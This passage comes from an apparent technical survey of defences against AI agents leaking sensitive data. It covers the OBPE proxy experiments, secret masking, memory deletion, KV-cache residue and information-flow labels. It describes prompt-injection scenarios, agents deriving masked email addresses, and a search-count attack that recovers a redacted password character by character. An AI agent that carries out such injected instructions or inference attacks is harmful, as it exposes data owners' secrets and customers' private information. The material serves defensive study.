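| `ρ` | The narrowed request: the query, the record limit and any arguments for a change |
| `C` | The credential used at the backend |
| `B_C(ρ)` | The raw response to that request under that credential |
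| `φ_R` | The test each record must pass, which combines the data owner's test and the agent's |
| `Filter` | Keeps the records that pass |
| `F′` | The policy-controlled fields that the agent may receive |
| `I` | Identifiers, such as issue numbers, that the connector lists as non-sensitive and the policy approves |
| `Project` | Keeps only the fields in `F′` or `I` |
| `μ` | The masks for the remaining content |
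| `Encode` | Puts the result into the format of a tool response |
| `Sanitize` | The final cleanup, which always runs |
| `E_A` | What agent `A` receives |

### The data owner's limit

Two parties write the rules. The data owner, such as the team that runs the tracker, sets the maximum for every agent. Whoever builds an agent can add a policy for that agent, but it can only reduce what the owner allows. For the issue summary, the two policies might combine like this:

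| | Data owner's policy | Agent's policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Permit reading | No further limit | Permit |
| Query | Issues not marked confidential | Open issues in payments | Open payments issues not marked confidential |
| Most records returned | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | Title, status, description, priority | Title, status, description, reporter's email | Title, status, description |
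| Text | Mask credentials | No further limit | Mask credentials |

The agent's policy lists the reporter's email, but the agent won't receive it because the owner's policy doesn't list it. In each row, the proxy applies both parties' restrictions. Since it doesn't matter which restriction it applies first, nobody can widen access by rearranging the rules. Millstone and colleagues express the limit as:

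```
T(Π_{S,A}) ⊆ T(Π_S)
```

Here `Π_S` is the proxy's plan for a call under the owner's policy alone, and `Π_{S,A}` is its plan once the agent's policy is added. `T` is the set of exchanges a plan allows. The formula therefore means that adding the agent's policy never allows an exchange that the owner's policy alone would refuse.

The proof holds only if all traffic passes through the proxy, the connector describes the data correctly, and the platform supplies the agent's identity. Identity matters because an agent without its own policy gets the owner's full maximum, so a restricted agent could gain access by posing as an unrestricted one. The proof also doesn't cover new permit rules added by the owner, which can expand access, and no proof can establish that the owner chose the right maximum.

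### The issue containing a password

Suppose the issue about the failed login looks like this in the tracker:

```
{ "id": 2093,
  "project": "payments",
  "title": "Login fails after Tuesday's update",
  "status": "open",
  "reporter_email": "sam@example.com",
  "description": "Connected as billing_app, password: Wren47Kettle.
                  The page timed out after 30 seconds." }
```

With the combined policy in the table, the agent would receive:

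```
{ "id": 2093,
  "title": "Login fails after Tuesday's update",
  "status": "open",
  "description": "Connected as billing_app, password: [REDACTED].
                  The page timed out after 30 seconds." }
```

The agent can still report that the page timed out. Denying access to the whole issue would also have protected the password, but the engineer's summary would have left out a bug.

The mask filters out only credentials, so it would not remove a customer's hidden instruction to email the contents of every login issue. The model might still follow it, but the email would no longer contain the password.

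Filtering can also mislead the agent. If two of fourteen open issues are confidential, the agent may tell the engineer that there are twelve. A note about missing records would prevent this mistake but would reveal that confidential issues exist.

### Removing a field and searching text

Removing a field gives a firmer guarantee than masking a pattern. If the proxy removes the description, the password in it is guaranteed not to appear in that response, whereas a search for passwords can miss one. Millstone and colleagues describe pattern masking as best effort.

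Secrets are hard to detect in issue reports. For *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024), Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues searched public GitHub issues using 761 credential patterns and labeled 54,148 of the matching strings by hand. Only 5,881 were real secrets, and many of the others were harmless strings such as commit hashes and build numbers. On the test set, pattern matching alone had a precision of 6.8%, so a proxy that masked every match would hide about fourteen harmless strings for each real secret. The engineer might need some of those strings to find the bug.

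The best detector in the study was Qwen-7B, a language model trained to judge each string from the text around it. It found 836 of 888 real secrets and wrongly flagged 46 of 7,235 harmless strings. Its true miss rate is probably higher than 52 in 888, because the test included only strings that matched at least one pattern. A sentence such as "the password is the office street name plus 47" might not match any pattern.

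Removing fields is more reliable, but the proxy has to know which fields a tool returns. Few MCP tools declare them (234 of the 1,856 that Shi and colleagues collected), so a company usually has to describe the fields itself and keep the description accurate.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes an agent system for hotels that avoids some of this work by masking values according to column names. The system does this in the single function that formats every tool's results, so the mask automatically applies to a new tool that returns an email column. It also masks some values unnecessarily, such as a public switchboard number in a column called `phone`. Guest names stay visible because a front-desk manager who asks who is arriving today needs them.

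Redpanda's own product addresses a different problem, changes to the fields in a response. According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026), if a rule masks a field that isn't in the response, the gateway denies the call by default, which catches fields renamed at the source. But fields that no rule mentions normally pass through, so a newly added field would reach the model unless the administrator had switched to a list of allowed fields. The feature is still in preview, and some of Redpanda's gateways save these rules but don't enforce them, although the interface displays a warning.

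### How Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE

The experiment used 71 tasks, grouped into 35 scenarios, in simulated versions of Jira (an issue tracker) and ServiceNow (which companies use to manage support requests). The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 combinations of model and protection ran every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials.

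The main comparison used three arrangements. In the first, the agent had only a short description of its role and tools. The second added six data-handling rules to the prompt. The third kept those rules and put the OBPE proxy between the agent and its tools.

Twenty of the tasks also had a persistent attacker, played by Claude Opus 4.7, which could rephrase its request after each of the agent's replies, for up to 15 turns. The attacker didn't know OBPE's rules.

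A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs recorded at least one of three events:

- Protected data entered the model's context.
- The final answer contained an exact protected value.
- A forbidden change took effect in the backend.

Two language models judged what could not be determined from the logs, including whether an answer paraphrased a protected fact and whether the agent did the task. The main figures are based on Claude Opus 4.8's judgments, with GPT-5's used as a check. Millstone and colleagues called a trial "safe-useful" if the agent completed permitted work using the expected tools, with no trace failure and no judged disclosure.

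| Outcome, all four models | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Answer revealed a protected fact, as judged | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
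| Requested task done, as judged | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The six rules reduced exact disclosures in the agents' answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but exposure to secrets in what the agents read fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. A model often can't identify a record as containing a secret until it has opened the record, and by then no rule in the prompt can prevent the exposure.

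OBPE reduced trace failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. These percentages count every trial equally, so scenarios with more tasks carry more weight. One scenario had 12 tasks, while 23 had only one. Millstone and colleagues therefore planned a paired comparison that counts each scenario once. In that comparison, the trace failure rate was 41.2 percentage points lower with OBPE than with the prompt alone (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The reduction ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points across the four models. Of the 34 scenarios that could be compared, none favored the prompt alone and 11 were tied.

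OBPE reduced trace failures by about as much whether or not the prompt included the rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the rules, OBPE cut its failure rate from 61.9% to zero. When it didn't have them, the rate fell from 59.5% to 1.0%.

### Which steps prevented the failures

In another set of trials with Sonnet, Millstone and colleagues added OBPE's controls in stages. "Protected" in the table means a trial had no trace failure.

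| Controls | Protected | Task done | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on calls, narrowed queries and record filters | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus field removal | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masks for whole fields and limits on changes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masks for patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

The first row covers roughly what a good call-site check or a narrow credential can do. With only these controls, more than half of the trials still failed, because a permitted record could contain a note, an address or a key that the agent wasn't supposed to receive.

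In the paired comparison, field removal prevented failures in another 9.9% of cases, the third stage in 7.8% and pattern masking in 11.5%. The third stage combined two controls, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The 100% in the last row means the patterns matched every secret the team had planted where it mattered. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that secrets in real issue reports would be harder to match.

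### Checking the answer instead

Some systems have a second model review what the agent writes, rather than changing the tools. To test this approach, Millstone and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each of the Sonnet agent's messages and either pass or replace it. The agent also had the six rules in its prompt.

Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of these trials, close to the 61.9% for Sonnet with the six rules alone. The reviewer receives text only after the tools have run, so it can't prevent exposure or undo a change. It also required 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The agent completed the requested task in 58.7% of trials with the reviewer and 66.2% with OBPE.

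A trial counted as a failure if the agent read a password, even if the reviewer then removed it from the reply, so the 58.6% doesn't measure how well the reviewer kept secrets out of the answers. The result gives a company good reason not to rely on a reviewer to prevent exposure to the agent, but it is weaker evidence on whether to add one as a final check on what users receive.

### The fall in completed tasks

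Agents completed the requested task in 79.1% of trials with the prompt alone and 60.9% with OBPE. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy denied ten of the 71 tasks and deferred two. The judge was still instructed to treat the forbidden operation as the task to complete, and none of these twelve tasks succeeded with OBPE.

If the agents with only the prompt completed those twelve tasks about as often as the other tasks, the refusals account for roughly 13 of the 18 percentage points. The remaining five or so would come from tasks that OBPE permitted but whose requests or responses it changed. The judge found that agents completed 71.7% of these. Some of these tasks probably needed information that the proxy had removed.

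The deferred tasks might have succeeded in a real deployment, where somebody could approve them. The released version of OBPE can hold a call but can't resume it.

### How much the experiment establishes

Most of the 57.6% failure rate comes from counting exposure as a failure. Without the proxy, the tools return complete records, so an agent fails as soon as it opens a record containing a secret, however carefully it behaves afterward. This definition of failure gives any filter on responses a large advantage over any prompt. It also affects the safe-useful rate, because exposure disqualifies a trial there too.

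Counting exposure is reasonable if the data should never reach the model, as with the Copilot emails. For a company that cares only about what the agent discloses or changes, the other rows are more relevant. They show a smaller but still clear benefit from OBPE, with exact disclosures falling from 3.7% to 0.2% and forbidden changes from 5.5% to zero. The difference is clearer in the attacker's trials, where the first judge found that the agent had revealed a protected fact in 39 of 230 answers (about 17%) with the prompt alone and in 3 of 226 (about 1%) with OBPE.

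Most of the tasks also involve situations where a policy should act, so the 57.6% failure rate without OBPE doesn't predict how often agents would fail in ordinary work. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through OBPE unchanged. The agents completed 90.0% of those, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work.

Redpanda has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) advertises OBPE with a scenario much like the invented one, in which a customer pastes an API key into a ticket and an agent with access to fifty boards repeats it. The team also built the simulated systems, tasks and policies, which makes it easier for the rules to fit the data. However, the team fixed the tasks and scoring before the main run and released the code and transcripts, so others can check the calculations.

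Because of a fault, the simulated backend failed to process the proxy's combination of the agent's conditions and the policy's in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of them it applied a broader filter than it should have, and in the rest it lost the sort order, which could change which records fit under the limit. Without these trials, the paired reduction is 40.5 points instead of 41.2, so the fault didn't produce the main result. But the proofs assume that the backend combines queries correctly, and the authors' own backend didn't always do so.

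Another 39 of the 3,621 trials didn't finish, nearly all because of a bug in the attacker's program. The reduction in the main comparison could range from 33.8 to 43.1 points, depending on how one fills in the missing security results. The simulated systems also left out formatted text and complex records. The experiment didn't test OBPE with MCP servers, where Redpanda's product runs.

### Addresses the agent worked out

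In four of the 1,065 trials with OBPE, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never entered the context. The agent constructed the address from the person's name and the company's usual address format. Some of these answers included the address while explaining why the agent wouldn't disclose it.

The proxy had worked as designed. It removed the address from the response, but the name and the format were permitted information, and together they were enough for the agent to guess the address. OBPE doesn't check the agent's prose. To prevent the guess, the data owner would have to hide the name or the format, and an agent that can't mention anyone's name is much less useful in an issue tracker.

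Several tool results can together support a sensitive conclusion that none of them supports alone. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents can do harmless tasks without stating such conclusions. In one example, Qwen3-32B concluded from a series of records that a marker concerned someone's custody and court outcome. Checking each record separately would give no reason to remove any of them.

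### What row counts revealed

In another trial, OBPE masked the email field in every response but still let the agent search by it. The agent searched for addresses containing `@partner` and got two matches. It then searched for `yara` and for `singh` and got one match for each. It never received an address, but it could infer a good deal about one from the match counts. The logs recorded no failure, and the two judges disagreed about how much the answer had revealed.

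This happened because the backend runs the query on the real values before the proxy masks the response, so the number of results depends on those values. Masking in ordinary databases has the same weakness. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends masking for databases that an AI agent queries through MCP. But Tripathy's *Dynamic Data Masking* (2026), on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, cautions that users may be able to infer masked values through filters, which is expected behavior for this feature.

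The password in the invented example could leak in the same way. Suppose `list_issues` accepts a search term, and the tracker matches it against the original descriptions. Every response would show only `[REDACTED]` in place of the password, but the agent could search for `password: W`, find that an issue matches, and then try `password: Wa`, `password: Wb` and so on. If the search is case-sensitive, each of the password's 12 characters takes at most 62 tries, one for every letter and digit. An agent with an injected instruction could run the maximum of 744 searches in minutes.

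Other parts of a response, such as the order of the results, error messages and the time a query takes, can reveal similar information. Masks can too. For example, one Redpanda mask replaces each value with a fixed code, so the same email address always produces the same code. This lets an agent group records by person without knowing who the person is, but if it learns whose code one record contains, it can identify that person in every other record with the same code.

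### Absence of a value and absence of information

Removing a value from a response means only that the response no longer contains it. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing the agent can observe would change if the hidden value were different. A test for it could run the same searches on two copies of the tracker that differ only in Yara Singh's address. If the search for `yara` returns one match in the first copy and none in the second, information about the address has reached the agent. OBPE doesn't claim noninterference.

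Noninterference would stop the leak through row counts, but it would not stop an agent from guessing addresses. An agent that combines a name with a company's usual address format makes the same guess whatever the hidden field contains. The guess is correct because the hidden field can be predicted from the permitted ones. The data owner therefore has to consider what an agent could work out from the fields it may receive, as well as which fields to hide.

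### Remedies nobody has tested here

Millstone and colleagues list several possible defenses against the row-count leak but tested none of them. The most direct is to ban the agent from filtering on hidden fields while still letting the proxy do so. The proxy needs these filters to enforce its own rules, for example to exclude confidential issues. However, a support agent could then not look up a customer's ticket by email address, even when the customer had just supplied the address.

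Database products already offer something close to this. According to *Using Dynamic Data Masking*, Snowflake applies a column's mask everywhere the column appears in a query, including the search conditions. A search for `yara` would therefore run against the masked text and find nothing. Another Snowflake feature hides a column only in the final results, and Snowflake's *Projection policies* warns that users can still filter by the hidden column. They can also match it against a table of their own and read the matching values there.

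The backend could also set a minimum group size, refusing to report a count below five, for instance, so that the agent never learns that exactly one address contains `singh`. But Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that users can almost always get around a ban on small groups by asking about larger ones. Suppose a payments team of 12 people has total pay of $960,000, and the 11 who aren't managers have total pay of $830,000. Both groups are large enough to report, but subtracting one total from the other gives the manager's pay, $130,000. Snowflake offers a feature of this kind and acknowledges in *Aggregation policies* that someone with enough queries could potentially recover a single row.

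Since such attacks usually need several queries, a proxy could limit how much an agent learns in total. *Trident* (2026) sets such a limit in a system where one model reads the data and another plans the work. The planner never receives free text from the data, only answers from fixed lists. Each answer counts toward the limit as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit and a choice among eight counts as three.

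Such a budget would have to be small, because identifying one person among 1,000 employees takes only about ten bits, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. An agent doing legitimate work could easily make ten searches in a morning. The proxy would also need a reliable record of earlier queries across sessions and agents, because an attacker could otherwise divide the questions among several of them. The plans for OBPE include a control based on past calls, but the released version can't run it.

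For information that must not leak at all, Snowflake recommends leaving the column out of the data or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that one person's record has little effect on them. Noise can protect a statistic about salaries but not a password in a bug report, which is better kept out of the tracker. When Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 50 software practitioners, none used an automated tool to find secrets in issue reports. A scanner that runs when someone submits an issue would make some of the same mistakes as a mask on the response, but it could prompt the person who pasted the string to confirm whether it was a real secret.

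## What can be undone after the model has read sensitive data

A filter will sometimes miss a password, which then enters the model's context for the current session. By the time anyone notices, there may also be copies in summaries, long-term memory, logs, caches and the contexts of other agents. The agent may also have used the password outside the system, for example by sending it in an email. A company can clear a context completely and delete the copies it finds, but it can rarely recall a sent email.

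### A password read at step 2

Suppose the engineer's agent works through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Where the password is afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the open payments issues | Only in the tracker |
| 2 | It reads issue 2093 | Also in the context |
| 3 | It writes a summary that includes the login details, saves it to long-term memory and emails it to the payments team | Also in the summary, the memory store, the email and possibly the logs of both calls |
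| 4 | The harness deletes the text of issue 2093 from the context | In all the same places, except the deleted text |

A summary that leaves out the password can still depend on it. The model may have called the issue urgent because it contained a password, or searched the tracker for other mentions of `billing_app`. Searching that summary for the password would find nothing to delete, even though the password influenced what the model wrote.

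Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, base their definition of forgetting on this comparison. The agent has forgotten a secret if its state matches that of an identical agent that never received it. They write the agent's state after each step as:

```
R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)
```

`R_t` is the agent's working state after step `t`, including its plans and cache. `o_t` is what it receives from outside at that step, and `F` is the combined effect of the model and harness. If the secret arrives at step `τ`, both agents have the same state up to step `τ − 1`, so the harness can restore that state. The real agent computed every later state from one that contained the secret. Unless the harness can trace exactly what the secret influenced, it can't certify any of those states as clean and has to rerun the steps without the secret, which takes `T − τ + 1` steps if the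 latest step is `T`. In the example, the harness would rerun steps 2 and 3, or 39 steps if nobody noticed the password until after step 40.

Yao and colleagues compared this method with nine others on three small models. Deleting the stored memory record didn't reduce leakage at all. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work when they asked one question, but a set of six probing questions always revealed the secret. When they redacted the source, the agent never repeated a preference the user had withdrawn, but still acted on it in 80% of episodes. Rerunning the affected steps worked as well as restarting the whole session and needed as little as a ninth of the recomputation.

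They assume in their proof that the agent has had no lasting effect on the outside world since it received the secret. The example agent sent an email at step 3, and rerunning that step would send a second, cleaner email without recalling the first. A harness can undo more if it delays such actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which buffering external actions until a check approved them reduced irreversible mistakes.

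### What each measure can reverse

| Measure | Current context | Copies elsewhere | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the answer | No change | No change | Can prevent disclosure in that answer |
| Delete or compact the context | Removes the original text, but perhaps not what the model derived from it | No change | No change |
| End the session | Clears it | No change | No change |
| Clear memory and logs | No change | Removes the copies that someone finds | No change |
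| Replace the secret | Makes the old value useless | Makes the old value useless | Prevents further use, but doesn't undo earlier use |

Reviewing the answer comes too late to prevent exposure, as Millstone and colleagues' reviewer showed, and it covers only one of the ways data can spread. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs of agents on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. When several agents shared a task, 27.2% of final answers contained sensitive data that the task didn't require. Such data appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and in their shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of all runs, the answer was clean but a message or the shared memory was not, so reviewing answers would have missed the leak. The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AgentLeak* also counts unnecessary sharing between agents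 as a leak, even if no outsider sees it.

Compacting the context replaces older text with a summary, usually to save space. Shah and Kathrotia describe harnesses that move the full text to a session history during compaction and can reload it later, so the password can still be retrieved. The summary may also keep the password and lose the rule against repeating it. In one test they cite, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

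Text that the harness has deleted from the transcript can still affect the model through the server's KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations so that the server doesn't have to process the same text twice. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had an application reject a line of work that named an attacker's address, then delete that work from the transcript while keeping the cache. In 25 of 63 test cases, the model later sent a sensitive file to that address, even though the address no longer appeared in the request. This never happened after they rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript. It also didn't happen when they overwrote the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length, so the deleted content was the cause.

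Of the seven models, two failed in all nine of their cases and three never failed. The problem occurs only if an application keeps a session's cache after a deletion. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request don't have this problem, and Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of hosted providers as unknown. A company that runs its own models can rebuild the cache whenever it removes something from a transcript.

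Ending the session is the most reliable way to clear the context, but it doesn't delete anything the agent has saved. If the summary from step 3 is in long-term memory, the harness may load it into the next session.

### Copies in memory and logs

In many memory systems, a model writes summaries and facts from the conversation for later use, and deleting the original message does not remove them. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent an invented secret, letting the system build a summary, deleting the original record and then asking for the secret. An agent running Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact answer in 68% of cases on one set of profiles and 64% on another. An otherwise identical agent that had not received the secret never gave it.

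Their summaries copied the records word for word, so this result shows that agents will repeat a surviving copy, but not how often ordinary summaries contain one. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had models write the memory themselves. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of them exactly into its summaries and facts. After an ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of the 71. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys to the deleted messages reduced this only to 67, because the copies were encrypted with different keys.

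Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0, an open-source memory system, with six messages that contained three secrets. They searched for the related memories and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories contained a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk because mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history database. Deletion is limited in other systems too. The memory tool in *Verifiable Memory* (2026) hides a deleted entry from ordinary searches but keeps its content for inspection. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT handles deletion separately for memory, chat history, files and connected apps.

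Searching memory for the secret's text can also miss information that reveals it. In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a secret in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. The complete secret appeared nowhere in memory, but three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Reliable deletion therefore requires a record of each memory's sources. When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, the agents recovered no secrets. Ameur and colleagues achieve the same effect with encryption. Their system, Linera, derives each memory's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key makes every memory derived from that message unreadable, even in backups that the company can't edit. None of the 71 secrets was recoverable afterward.

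This also destroys harmless memories that the model wrote with the secret in view. If the user asks the system to forget a random share `p` of messages, the chance that a memory survives is roughly:

```
(1 − p)^f
```

`f` is the number of messages that fed into the memory. If users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The smaller batches also led to better answers. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may copy secrets more or less often.

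Neither method affects a copy that has left the memory system, such as the email from step 3. A saved answer can also reach someone who shouldn't have it. Silverlock points out that if an agent caches an answer it produced with Alice's permissions and reuses it for Bob, it bypasses the check on Bob.

Logs are harder to clean because the company needs them to find the other copies. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record every transfer of data, including each write to memory, and keep the related session history for as long as the memory exists. The company could use such a log to trace the summary to issue 2093, but the log could also contain the password. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which can be matched without revealing the original, and restricting or encrypting any full text that reviewers need. Logs have had less testing than memory. El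 Yagoubi and colleagues define them as a possible leak but didn't measure them in their main experiment.

### Replacing the secret

If the model has read a password, the most effective response is to change it. Every copy of the old password then stops working, including those in the summary, the email and the logs, and any that nobody has found. Silverlock notes that credentials left behind in memory and logs can be used again. The company should change the password before it starts deleting copies, because a search through logs can take days and an attacker needs only one working copy.

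Changing the password doesn't undo anything an attacker has already done with it, such as copying the customer database. The company should therefore check who logged in as `billing_app` between step 2 and the change.

Many kinds of sensitive data, such as a patient's epilepsy diagnosis, can't be replaced after an agent reveals them. A bank account number can be, with some trouble, if the customer opens another account. The less a company can do after a leak, the stronger its reason to remove the data before the model receives it. A clinic should probably accept more false alarms from a filter on diagnoses than a software company accepts from a filter on test passwords.

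### Closing the way out

When cleanup can't undo an exposure, the company can still try to keep the data from leaving the session. To steal data through injection, an attacker needs all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outside communication. The example agent reads private data in the issues and untrusted content in the customers' reports, and it can send data out by email. It needs the issues and the reports to write the summary, so the administrator should remove the email tool.

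Model Context Protocol notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers. The developers of the tracker and email tools may therefore not expect them to be used together, but the harness, or a gateway that keeps a record of earlier calls, can detect when they are.

Removing the email tool may leave other ways for the agent to send data out. It can put data in an issue comment that customers can read, or in the URL of a web request. An agent with unrestricted shell access has many more channels, and only limits on its network connections will close most of them.

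The trifecta also describes only theft by injection. An agent that reads no untrusted content can still send a password to the wrong colleague by mistake.

### Labels that follow the data

Removing every outward channel would make many agents useless. Information-flow control is more selective. It attaches labels to data and checks them when the agent tries to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach in FIDES, a Microsoft system.

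In FIDES, data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one issue and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either issue came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

Code outside the model checks labels that record whether data is trusted and who may read it before each tool call. It can refuse a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and it can refuse to send data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. A paraphrase of a password has the same label as the original, so rewording doesn't get it past the check.

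These rules severely restrict an ordinary agent. After the example agent reads one customer's report, its entire context is untrusted, and it can no longer email the summary to anyone. FIDES therefore keeps restricted results out of the main model's context. It stores them under a name such as `#read_issue_0` and shows the model only the name. The main model can call a second, isolated model with no tools to summarize `#read_issue_0`. The summary is also stored under a name, which the main model can pass to the email tool without reading the text. The harness fills in the text, then checks the recipient against the summary's label before it lets the call run.

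The main model sometimes needs a fact from the hidden text to decide what to do next. FIDES can limit the isolated model's reply to yes or no, and a policy can allow that small amount of untrusted information.

With these policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, and with o1 it completed 16% more. OpenAI released both models in 2024. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through which calls the agent makes or their order. If an agent updates an issue only when the hidden password begins with W, anyone who can see the update learns the first letter. Costa and colleagues say preventing this would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible changes after the agent has read anything secret.

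CaMeL, another system of this type, separates the agent's plan from the data it handles and restricts how outside data can influence the agent, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Later systems extend labels to more situations. *SPA* (2026) applies them to agents that keep data between requests, and also checks what the agent displays to the user, whereas FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FLOWSEAL, which tracks every record the agent has read and checks the whole set before the agent sends anything out. The paper criticizes FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model, but in FIDES, as Costa and colleagues designed it, the loop that runs the tools enforces the policy.

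Labels don't remove a secret from a context that already contains it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, an agent protected only by labels leaked as often as one that took no steps to remove the secret.

Sensitivity labels also tend to spread until they block useful work, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents without using a language model and counted the calls made under a sensitive label. Connecting agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the spread. In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under a sensitive label than direct connections did. Labels still spread in the best arrangement because the simulation had no way to remove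 them.

Removing a label requires someone, or a rule, to decide that the data is safe to release. *Sightline* (2026) tries to avoid adding some unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced each call. In its tests, no attack call got past a policy against untrusted data. A wrong estimate could still omit a label that matters, so the method is easier to justify for a calendar than for medical records.

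### The Trust Ratchet

Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, part of Cloudflare's access model, removes some of an agent's permissions when it requests protected data. The harness holds the response outside the model's context while this happens, in four steps:

1. It switches the task to a more restricted set of permissions, which the policy has defined in advance.
2. Each enforcement point stops using the old permissions and clears any decisions it has saved.
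3. The harness cancels or finishes work already in progress, and the network closes or rechecks open connections.
4. Every enforcement point confirms the change, and only then does the harness release the response to the model.

If a confirmation is missing or late, the harness withholds the response. Permissions have to be removed before the response is released because an agent can have several calls running at once. If the harness released issue 2093 and removed the email permission one second later, the agent could email the password before the restriction took effect.

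In Silverlock's finance example, the agent requests a payment processor's report. The ratchet closes the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support, but leaves it two ledger reads and one way to post a result. A ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness refuses the agent's attempt to do so, and the network would refuse a direct connection to the processor's support service. The result the agent can post has a fixed format with a status, some totals and no free text, so there is little room to hide an account history in it.

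Nobody can restore the lost permissions during the task. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and any protected data moved into that task keeps its classification unless an authorized step lowers it. This prevents a tired employee from restoring permissions by clicking "approve," but it also blocks harmless work.

The ratchet works only on responses that have been identified as protected. If it relies on a scanner to find passwords in issues, it won't act on any the scanner misses. The administrator could instead classify every issue description as protected, but the agent would then lose the email tool as soon as it opened an issue. That would be fine for an agent that only shows the engineer a summary. The ratchet also can't prevent leaks through a destination that remains open, or through a path that the harness and network don't control.

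### When exposure may do no harm

If nothing can leave the session, a company may reasonably ask why it matters that the model read a password. El Yagoubi and colleagues themselves separate exposure inside an agent, which they consider necessary for useful work, from unauthorized transfer and from actual harm. Reading a password doesn't change the model's weights. If the agent writes a summary without it and the session then disappears, no unauthorized person has learned anything. Filtering has costs too, since it can remove details the agent needs. The argument is sound when the following conditions hold:

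- The harness and network close every outward channel before the data arrives, including messages to other agents.
- Everyone who receives the answer may see everything in the context.
- Nothing from the session remains in a memory, log or cache that unauthorized people or later sessions can reach.
- The agent can't use the secret within the session, for example by logging in to the billing database.
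- The company and its model provider may process the data in this way.

The issue summary can meet all of these conditions. The engineer is allowed to read the payments issues herself, and the agent needs no email, memory or database access. A customer support agent fails the second condition because customers aren't allowed to see everything it reads. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations often fails the third.

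The last condition concerns permission, so closing the session can't satisfy it. Copilot Chat broke its customers' policy just by reading the labeled emails. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that EU data protection law and US health privacy rules require organizations to limit even internal use of data to what is necessary.

### Permitted calls that add up

Labels and the Trust Ratchet both track what an agent has read, so they can stop it from emailing a restricted file it read earlier, as in PhantomPolicy's session-leak cases. They offer much less protection when each piece of data is harmless on its own and only the combination is sensitive.

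Suppose all employees and contractors may read three issues in the tracker. One is about a supplier's contract ending in March, another is a request for an export of the supplier's data, and the third is a request to test a competitor's service. Together they suggest that the company is about to change suppliers. FIDES's rule lets a summary of all three go to anyone who may read each one, including every contractor, because no label on the individual issues records that they are more sensitive together.

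To prevent this, someone would have to list the sensitive combinations in advance. AgentCap does this for tools by refusing a token that would complete a forbidden combination. A company can list a few dozen pairs of tools, but not every set of facts from which a reader could draw a conclusion.

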